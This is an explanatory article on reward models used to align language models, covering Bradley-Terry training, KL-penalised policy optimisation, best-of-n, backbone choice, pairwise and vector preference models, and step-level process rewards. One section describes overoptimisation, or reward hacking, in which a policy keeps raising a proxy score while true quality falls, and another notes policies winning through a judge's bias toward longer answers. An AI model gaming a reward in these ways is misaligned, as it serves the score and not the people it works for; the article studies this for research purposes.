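# Reward model architectures for aligning language models

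## What a reward model does in alignment fine-tuning

A large language model is first trained on a vast collection of documents to predict which token (a word or piece of a word) probably comes next. Answering questions helpfully and safely is a different skill, and alignment fine-tuning is the further training that narrows the gap. The model produces far too many answers during this training for people to judge them all. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second network, called the reward model, to predict them, and use its scores instead. The language model that learns from these scores is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

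Some fine-tuning needs no learned reward model. If a program can check an answer, by running unit tests on code or comparing a number with the known solution, the result can serve as the reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using such checks to train its language model in order to avoid a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these checks only work where a reference solution already exists. Most of them also return only a pass or fail at the end, and they can't grade open-ended writing such as a letter of condolence.

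Recent pipelines often use both preference scores and automatic checks such as unit tests. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put RLHF last of eight stages in *Rufus-Air*, an open training recipe from Amazon. They reasoned that a policy can game a preference score more easily than a unit test, so it should spend the least time training against the preference score. The RLHF stage still raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

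### One prompt through the pipeline

The standard pipeline took shape at OpenAI. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train a model that summarised Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to general instructions, such as writing a short story about a bear who befriends a seal, and produced the InstructGPT models.

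The first step is to train the model to imitate human answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 training prompts paired with such answers. The resulting model can write a passable story. Stiennon and colleagues describe a weakness of imitation, which is that the training objective penalises a departure from the human text regardless of whether it is an invented fact or a harmless synonym.

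In the next step, people compare the supervised model's answers. The model generates two stories for the same prompt, which differ because it samples its words at random. Suppose the bear gets home in story A but is left on the beach in story B. A labeller marks A as better, and the prompt, chosen answer and rejected answer together become one item of preference data. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having labellers rank four to nine answers at once; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Comparison has a practical advantage over grading. OpenAI's earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10, but labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the policy changed.

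The reward model then trains on these comparisons until it tends to score answers like A above answers like B. In the last step, the policy starts as a copy of the supervised model and generates answers to new, unlabelled prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT). The reward model scores each answer, and training adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

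### From a preference to a score

A labeller supplies a choice between two answers, and the reward model has to supply a number for each. The bridge is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at A's share of the total:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Strengths of 3 and 1 give A a 75% chance. A network finds it easier to output a number that may be negative, so, as Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out, one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

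$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. If the reward model scores the two bear stories 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5, $e^{-1.5}$ is about 0.22, and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/1.22, or 0.82.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ to a prompt $x$, the Bradley-Terry loss is

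$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

If the labeller chose story A, the loss in the example is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2. If the labeller chose B, it is −ln 0.18, or about 1.7. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score gap is one minus the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, so it is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Labels to which the model gave a low probability therefore have the most influence on training, which is efficient when they are correct but harmful when the labeller made a mistake.

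The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the same label equally well. Because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt, a 2.0 on the bear story and a 2.0 on a tax question need not mean the same thing. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The formula also assumes that each answer has one strength and that disagreement between labellers is noise around it, which doesn't hold when two groups of labellers have opposite tastes.

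### Training the policy without letting it wander

A policy that simply chased the highest score would soon produce text unlike anything the reward model met in training. The usual objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write it as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

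Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat, and the KL budget is the total divergence a developer is willing to accept. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

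The objective has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which reweights the starting model's answers according to their scores. If the two bear stories were the only possible answers and equally likely at the start, the better story's share would rise from 50% to 82% with $\beta = 1$ and to 95% with $\beta = 0.5$. If the starting model gave an answer zero probability, it stays at zero whatever its score.

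Nobody can compute this solution directly for real text, because it requires a sum over every possible answer. Three common methods use the scores in different ways:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, samples answers from the current policy, has the reward model score them, and updates the policy in small steps towards higher reward under the KL charge.
- Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone, draws n answers to each prompt, and returns the one with the highest score.
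- Online DPO (direct preference optimisation) samples answers from the current policy, uses a reward model or another judge to mark one of a pair as better, and trains the policy to raise the probability of that answer relative to the other, measured against the starting model.

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) explains, does not use a separate reward model. Online DPO gets its preference labels during training; *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an early form in which a prompted language model provided the labels. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for comparing such methods, PPO with a reward model did best among the training-time methods, raising a small model's win rate against OpenAI's Davinci003 from 44% to 55%.

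### What best-of-n costs in KL

Best-of-n changes no weights, yet it does change the distribution of answers, so it has a KL cost too. The cost follows from a short calculation. Place each answer on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1 according to the share of the starting model's answers that score below it. A single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale. The best of n lies below $u$ only if all n draws do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$. Hence

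$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of n samples gives a KL divergence from the original policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for four samples and 5.9 for a thousand. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses values of n up to 60,000, where log n is 11.00 and the subtracted fraction is almost exactly 1, so the divergence is 10.0 nats. Each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

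Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Drawing more samples can at most make it always give the good answer, a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the starting model, but the formula grows without limit. The calculation above fails in this case because it assumes that no two answers tie. The formula is close for long free-form answers, where the same text hardly ever comes up twice, but can be badly off for one-word answers. They also showed that best-of-n beats a single draw from the starting model at most n/(n+1) of the time, so four samples give a win rate of up to 80%, and most of the remaining improvement requires many more samples. This win rate is based on the reward model's own scores, which may be wrong.

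### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimisation

The proxy reward is the score that training pushes up. It stands in for what people want, but the reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons, so it is wrong about some answers. Checking whether answers really improve as the proxy reward rises requires a second measure that training does not optimize. Human judgement would be best but costs too much to collect at hundreds of checkpoints. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the judge. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 pairs that the large model had labelled, then treated the large model's score as the truth. This score from a stronger reference model is called the gold reward.

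As a policy trains, proxy and gold reward rise together at first, but later the gold reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Training past that point is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. Gao and colleagues found that the curves are regular enough to predict how far training against a given reward model can go before the gold reward starts to fall.

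Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same effect with human judges, which suggests that it is not an artefact of using a gold reward model. They trained summarising policies to different degrees against one reward model and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran opposite to what labellers preferred.

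Part of this is selection on error. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise, choosing the highest-scoring response partly selects for favourable noise, so the gold reward rises less than the proxy. But Gao and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold reward would still rise slowly. For it to fall, there must be a worse problem, such as errors that grow on responses unlike the reward model's training data. It is less clear how much the KL penalty helps. Ouyang and colleagues added one to mitigate overoptimisation, but in the PPO runs of Gao and colleagues it acted much like early stopping and gave no better gold reward at the same divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, so a budget of 10 nats allows different amounts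 of optimisation under different methods.

### Preference accuracy and its ceiling

The easiest way to test a reward model is to measure its preference accuracy, which doesn't require a policy. Preference accuracy is the share of unseen labelled pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. Guessing gets 50%. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% on labellers whose choices they had trained on and 69.6% on other labellers.

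Those numbers look less mediocre when compared with how well people predict each other. *DMoERM* (2024) puts the consistency of human preference labels at 60 to 75%, citing three earlier works. One of the three, the 2019 OpenAI paper, does not really belong in that range, because its labellers picked the best of four answers. They matched each other 38% and 46% of the time, where chance is 25%. The pairwise figures mostly fit. Dubois and colleagues measured 66% agreement, the researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another 73% of the time, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group of labellers for InstructGPT agreed 77.3% of the time, a little above the range.

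People do not always repeat their own earlier choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the noise does not come from differences between people.

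A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which human raters agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of people prefer one answer. Two random people then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always picks the majority's answer is right 80% of the time. If people are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the maximum accuracy equals the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 72.6% is therefore compatible with a maximum accuracy anywhere from about 73% to 84%. Having a panel rate each pair narrows this range. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements on AI-generated graphics, has five raters per pair and puts the average rater's accuracy on the panel's task at 74.1%. It treats any model accuracy above 78% on that data as a likely sign of leaked test data or faulty labels. The exact numbers will not carry over to text, but the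 method would. Liu and colleagues also warn that high accuracy is an incomplete guide to how useful the scores are downstream.

### Mixture-of-experts layers and LoRA

Several reward model designs borrow two devices from general language model engineering. The first is the mixture-of-experts layer. An ordinary transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes each token's internal vector $h$ through one feed-forward block per layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such blocks side by side, the experts, and a small router that computes a weight for each expert from $h$. Only the k experts with the largest weights run (top-k selection), and the layer outputs their weighted sum:

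$$\text{output} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top-}k} g_i(h)\, E_i(h)$$

With eight experts and k = 2, the router might give expert 3 a weight of 0.7 and expert 7 a weight of 0.3, and the other six would not run for that token. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a fraction of them at a time. The base model of Rufus-Air, for example, has 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Some reward models also apply this idea on a larger scale, where the experts are whole scoring heads or networks and the router acts once per prompt.

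LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes a large weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. $B$ is a tall thin matrix and $A$ a short wide one, and their shared inner width is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers, or 0.8% of the original's 16.8 million. Training usually starts with $B$ at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Because the corrections are small, a developer can keep many and attach each in turn to the same backbone, so several specialised reward models need little more storage than one.

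## The standard design: a language model with a scoring head

Most reward models are language models with the last layer replaced. In an ordinary language model, that layer converts the network's internal representation of the text so far into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token according to those scores. A scalar reward model instead has a much smaller layer, the reward head, which outputs one number. The rest of the network, called the backbone, starts with the language model's weights, and reward training adjusts the backbone and head together.

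### From text to a number

To score the story in which the bear gets home, the program joins the prompt and the story into a single sequence of tokens and adds an end-of-sequence token. The backbone produces a vector, called the hidden state, at every position. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries. The program keeps only the hidden state at the last real token, skipping any padding added to shorter texts in a batch. Each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its position, so only the last one reflects the complete answer.

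In the standard implementation that Lambert gives, a linear layer multiplies this vector by a list of learned weights and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_{\text{last}} + b$$

The head therefore has 4,096 weights and, in some implementations, one bias term $b$. The layer it replaces has 4,096 weights for each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, or about 525 million. Because the head is so small, nearly everything a reward model learns about good answers has to be stored in the backbone.

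Because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only score differences, $b$ cancels and its gradient is zero, so training never changes it. The scores therefore have no absolute zero, but this doesn't affect policy training. Adding a constant $c$ to all scores for a prompt multiplies every weight $e^{r/\beta}$ in the optimal policy by the same factor, which normalization cancels, and best-of-n still picks the same answer. The lack of an absolute zero does matter to a developer who wants to reject answers below a fixed score or find the prompts the policy handles worst.

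Reward models overfit easily, so most developers, according to Lambert, go through the preference data only once. The InstructGPT team found that the 36 pairs from one ranking of nine answers overlap so much that shuffling them into the dataset separately caused overfitting. The team therefore put all pairs from a prompt into the same batch and averaged their losses.

### Which backbone to start from

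In December 2024, half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard were built on Llama 3 models. RewardBench measures preference accuracy on 2,985 pairs of answers in four categories (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning), and its headline score is the average of the four accuracies. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues tested whether Llama's popularity was justified. They turned 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, into reward models using the same small dataset. They trained each model twice, once with the Bradley-Terry loss on preferences and once by regression on absolute ratings.

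| Backbone | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench, regression | RewardBench, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 | 67.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 | 78.0 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 77.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.1 | 80.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2 | 88.1 | 72.3 |

Within each of three size groups, the best backbone beat the Llama model by 3 to 14 percentage points. The top of that range overstates the winner's advantage, because it compares Gemma-2-2B with a Llama model less than half its size. But the 3-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models are almost the same size, and Qwen still led by 3.1 points with regression and 13.6 with Bradley-Terry.

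The backbone's earlier training also affects the score. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has public checkpoints from each stage of its fine-tuning. Among the regression-trained reward models, the one built on the plain pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9, while the one built on the Tülu checkpoint fine-tuned only to imitate good answers scored 84.2. Later checkpoints gave lower scores, with 81.6 after DPO and 80.2 after the final stage, reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Ahrabian and colleagues could not explain the drop, and the results come from a single model family.

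Their experiments took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so they also looked for a way to choose a backbone with less compute. Scores on several ordinary language model benchmarks correlated with reward model quality at 0.8 or more, but no single benchmark reliably identified the top few backbones. A formula combining four benchmarks with the parameter count did better, but they made this comparison on the same 40 models they had used to fit the formula. They trained no policies, so they judged the backbones only by RewardBench accuracy.

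### Comparisons or ratings

Regression can supply the missing zero. Annotators rate each answer on its own, and training minimises the squared difference between the reward model's output and the rating. A 3 for the bear story and a 3 for a tax answer are then on the same scale, provided that annotators rate consistently. OpenAI's labellers did not do so when they rated from 1 to 10.

For years nobody could compare the two methods fairly, because public datasets contained either ratings or preferences. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both for the same prompts and answers. Annotators at a data vendor rated each answer on five-point scales, then said which of the two was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers dropped pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed or their preferences cancelled out, which left 7,118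 pairs. Comparisons captured finer differences than ratings did. Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both had the same helpfulness rating.

This extra detail did not make the Bradley-Terry models better. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 backbone, regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss 91.5. Wang and colleagues then tried two ways to use the strength of each preference, coded as $m$ = 1, 2 or 3. One is a margin term, which Meta introduced for Llama 2:

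$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The other, which they call scaled Bradley-Terry, moves $m$ outside:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose a labeller finds the chosen story much better ($m = 3$) and the current score gap is 1.5. The ordinary loss is 0.20. The margin loss is 1.70 because the gap is 1.5 below the margin of 3, and it pushes the scores apart until the gap is well past 3. The scaled loss is 0.60, the same as if the pair had occurred three times in the data, and it sets no target for the gap.

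Adding the margin did not improve the score (91.5 again), but scaling raised it to 92.7, about level with regression. The best results came from using both kinds of data in sequence. Starting the scaled Bradley-Terry training from the finished regression model gave 93.7, and extrapolating the weights further in the direction of training gave 94.1, the highest score on the leaderboard at the time. Lambert also reports that Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at scale.

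In the smaller models of Ahrabian and colleagues, by contrast, regression beat Bradley-Terry for 37 of the 40 backbones, often by more than ten points. They conclude that regression depends less on a strong backbone. But their Bradley-Terry models trained for only one pass over fewer than 7,000 pairs, or about 100 weight updates. Their regression models had two passes, and five outputs whose weighting the researchers tuned on held-out preferences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, trained the same Llama-3.1-8B chat model with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on about 80,000 pairs, and it scored 90.6, compared with 68.7 for Ahrabian and colleagues' version. The large gap between regression and Bradley-Terry therefore probably reflects the small amount of training data more than a general difference between the two losses.

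A simpler way to use preference data is to label every chosen answer as good and every rejected answer as bad, then train an ordinary classifier on single answers. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models on two datasets where a gold reward model supplied the labels. It also found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt. A gold model can easily make such comparisons, but a person may struggle to say whether a story about a bear is better than an answer about taxes.

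### Keeping the backbone's text-generation ability

A new reward head starts with random weights. The first gradients pass through these weights to the backbone, so they can distort pretrained features before the head has learned anything useful. The reward loss also does nothing to preserve features that don't help separate the training pairs. If longer answers usually won in the training data, hidden states that encode length well and factual detail badly would work well on that data but fail on a new kind of answer.

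Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, address this by not discarding the old last layer. Their model has two heads on the same hidden states. The reward head learns from preferences as usual, while the original text-generation head continues to train on text, and the total loss is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

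The simplest version of the text loss also worked most reliably. It trains the model to give high probability to the chosen answers, and it needs no additional data. Predicting words requires a broad range of features, so the hidden states have to preserve those features, which then remain available for scoring unfamiliar answers.

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical motivation. They start from a worst case in which the reward model should fit the labels while an adversarial policy, limited by a KL penalty, maximizes the reward it receives from that model. Substituting the closed form given earlier for the best such policy produces text losses of this kind. The final design loosens the link between the reward and that policy by giving each its own head, so the derivation supports trying the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

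The experiments mostly support the idea. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone and 400,000 training pairs, preference accuracy on data like the training set rose only from 72.1% to 73.2%. On HHH-Alignment, an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it rose from 73.4% to 79.8%. With a tenth of the data, the gain on that test was larger, from 70.3% to 78.7%. Freezing the backbone completely protects its features most but did worst, at 66.4% with the full data, so the backbone has to change, but within limits.

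The text loss also helped when the reward models were used for optimisation. Yang and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model and ran best-of-n with up to 405 samples. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, the gold score rose by 1.5 with the text loss and by 0.5 without it. Under PPO with ordinary reward models, the gold score started to fall early while the proxy score climbed, whereas with the text loss both scores rose. The text loss still helped after the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels. However, the gold scores are synthetic, and none of the reward models had more than 10 billion parameters.

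### Models that read both answers at once

A scalar reward model scores each answer without access to the other. A pairwise preference model, such as PairRM, takes the prompt and both answers as one sequence and outputs the probability that the first answer is better. It can compare the answers point by point, but their order affects the result because tokens in the second answer can draw on the first, while tokens in the first cannot draw on the second. Zhang and colleagues note that the predictions remain quite asymmetric even when training shuffles the order. Running both orders and averaging the results removes the asymmetry but doubles the compute. Scoring 16 answers takes 16 passes through a scalar model, whereas comparing every pair takes 120 passes through a pairwise model, even with only one order per pair.

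What a pairwise model gains in exchange is the ability to represent circular preferences. Imagine three readers and three versions of the bear story. The first reader ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Every reader is perfectly consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. A scalar model would need $r_A > r_B$, $r_B > r_C$ and $r_C > r_A$, and these can't all hold. In numbers, a two-thirds preference requires a score gap of log 2, or 0.69, for each pair, so the three gaps should add up to 2.08. But

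$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

whatever the scores are. The best fit under the Bradley-Terry loss gives all three stories the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. More training data or a larger backbone would not help.

Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model to represent such cycles without reading answers in pairs. Like a scalar model, it passes each answer through the backbone once, but its head outputs a vector instead of a number, and a fixed formula compares two vectors. In the simplest case, each vector has two dimensions and length 1, and the score of one answer over another is the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second. If answers A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a score of 0.87, which corresponds to a 70% probability of being preferred. Swapping two answers only flips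 the sign of the score, so their order doesn't affect which one is preferred.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built four artificial cycles from a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The General Preference Model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models got between 50.0% and 62.9% right. They liken the Bradley-Terry results to random guessing, which is slightly unfair because any fixed ranking of three answers gets at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. The test also gives little evidence of how often people's preferences over real answers form cycles. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents a later method built on the same model, cites evidence that cycles do occur in human judgement.

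With a 2-billion-parameter backbone, the new model scored 82.3 on RewardBench and the Bradley-Terry model scored 74.9. With an 8-billion-parameter backbone, the scores were 91.9 and 90.6. Cyclic preferences are unlikely to explain these gains, because a cycle needs at least three responses and each prompt has only one pair. Some other feature of the design, such as the fixed length of the vectors, may have helped.

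To train a policy, Zhang and colleagues sampled several answers to each prompt and gave each one its average score against the others. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. Policies trained with the General Preference Model had a higher raw win rate than those trained with Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons, but their answers were longer every time. After the benchmark's correction for length, their win rate was lower in 10 of the 12. In one typical case, switching from Bradley-Terry to the General Preference Model raised the raw win rate from 42.1% to 45.6% but lowered the length-controlled rate from 40.0% to 36.1%. Much of the apparent improvement thus came from the judge's bias toward longer answers.

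The clock face also has a geometric weakness. Suppose a fourth story D is better than A, B and C. Its arrow would have to lie less than half a turn before each of the other three, which is impossible when they are spread evenly around the circle. Longer vectors give more room, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that for any fixed vector length there is some cycle that leaves no place for a clear winner. Their remedy is to add the two kinds of score together:

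$$s(A, B) = (r_A - r_B) + \text{cyclic score}(A, B)$$

The ordinary scalar part can rank D above all the others, and the vector part represents the cycle among them. The combined design outperformed both earlier designs on RewardBench 2, but the gain with a 2-billion-parameter backbone was only 1.23%.

### Giving the reward model access to the policy

In all these designs, developers normally finish the reward model before policy training starts. As the policy trains, its answers drift away from those the reward model was trained on. Retraining the whole reward model at every step would take too much computation. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) keep the backbone fixed and update a small part around the head, using the policy's hidden states as an additional input. "Aligned" in the name refers to keeping up with the policy, since the method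 adds no new human judgements.

As the policy generates an answer, the system saves the policy's last-layer hidden state for each token. The reward model processes the same answer and produces its usual last-token vector. A cross-attention module uses this vector to weight the policy's hidden states by relevance and combines them into a second vector of the same size. The head scores a weighted average of the two vectors. The weight starts entirely on the original vector and gradually shifts to the new one during training. For two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the module has about 34 million parameters, many more than a linear head but less than half a percent of the backbone.

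After each policy update, the system takes the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers to the same prompt, labels them as chosen and rejected, and trains the module and the head on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. A second loss term spreads out the scores within the group, because answers become more alike during training and their scores bunch together. The labels come from the reward model itself, so if it scores a bad answer above a better one, this training can strengthen the mistake.

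In practice the results improved. Huang, Xia and colleagues used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. With a Llama 3 8B policy, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%, and the answers became slightly shorter. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy gained less, from 21.9% to 24.8%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama run.

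The control experiments help separate the causes of the gain. Updating only the head, without the policy's hidden states, brought the Llama policy to 31.0%, a bit less than half of the total gain. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the result to 25.4%, below the result with the unmodified reward model, and adding the module without training it also gave a result below that baseline. The policy's hidden states therefore seem to carry useful information that helps only once the module has been trained to use it. The evidence on overoptimisation is less direct. The policy moved further from its starting point than under the ordinary reward model and still won more comparisons, but another language model judged those comparisons.

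## Scoring whole answers, steps or tokens

A scalar reward model uses only the last of the backbone's hidden states, but the same kind of head could give a score after each step or even each word. Whether that helps depends largely on whether trustworthy labels are available for those positions. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where solutions divide naturally into steps and a program can check the final answer.

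### One mistake, three kinds of score

Maya buys four notebooks at 3 dollars each, pays with a 20-dollar note and splits the change equally between two children. How much does each child get? Suppose a policy answers in three steps:

1. The notebooks cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars.
2. The change is 20 − 12 = 6 dollars.
3. Each child gets 6 ÷ 2 = 3 dollars.

The subtraction is wrong. The change is 8 dollars, and each child should get 4.

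An outcome reward model gives the whole answer one score, such as 0.04, which estimates the probability that the final result is correct. It trains on single answers labelled correct or incorrect, so it needs no preference pairs. A model counts as an outcome model more because of this label than because of where its head makes predictions. Lambert points out that early outcome models made a prediction at every token, but training pushed all those predictions towards the same final label.

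With only one score per answer, policy training treats every step alike. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for reasoning tasks, samples several answers to a prompt and makes each more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. Here it would make every token less likely, including those in the correct first step. This error eventually averages out because the first step also appears in answers that end correctly, but that takes many samples.

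A process reward model returns a score at the end of each step, say 0.98 for the first and 0.03 for the second. Its usual loss adds up one classification error per step:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if step $i$ is correct and 0 if not, and $r_i$ is the model's score. The policy can now learn to avoid the bad subtraction and keep the multiplication. Step 3 is awkward, because its division is right but it divides the wrong number. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, avoided the problem by training only on labels up to the first mistake.

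A token-level model would ideally give a low score to the "6" in step 2 without penalizing "20 − 12 =". Labelling individual tokens by hand is hardly practical, so token scores usually come from a model trained on labels for whole answers.

To rank complete answers, developers still have to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. The product penalises length. Ten steps scored at 0.95 each give 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. Taking the lowest step score is a common alternative.

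### Where step labels come from

The direct way to get step labels is to pay people to write them. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had labellers mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to only 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, they mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. In a smaller simulation, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

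The cheaper method estimates a step's quality by having a language model complete the solution several times from that step. A program then checks the final answers, so every problem needs a known answer. If $M$ of $N$ completions succeed, the step gets the label $M/N$. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes sampling eight completions per step. At that rate, a dataset the size of PRM800K would take 6.4 million completions.

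These labels are also noisy. Suppose a model continues from Maya's faulty subtraction eight times and corrects the error in one attempt. The step's label is then 1/8. Under the more lenient yes-or-no rule in *SCAN* (2025), a single success is enough for the wrong step to count as correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) identifies this kind of self-correction as a source of inflated labels. Labels can also be too low, when a weak model fails to finish a hard problem from a correct step. Completions measure a particular model's chance of success from that point, which Liu and colleagues distinguish from the correctness of the step.

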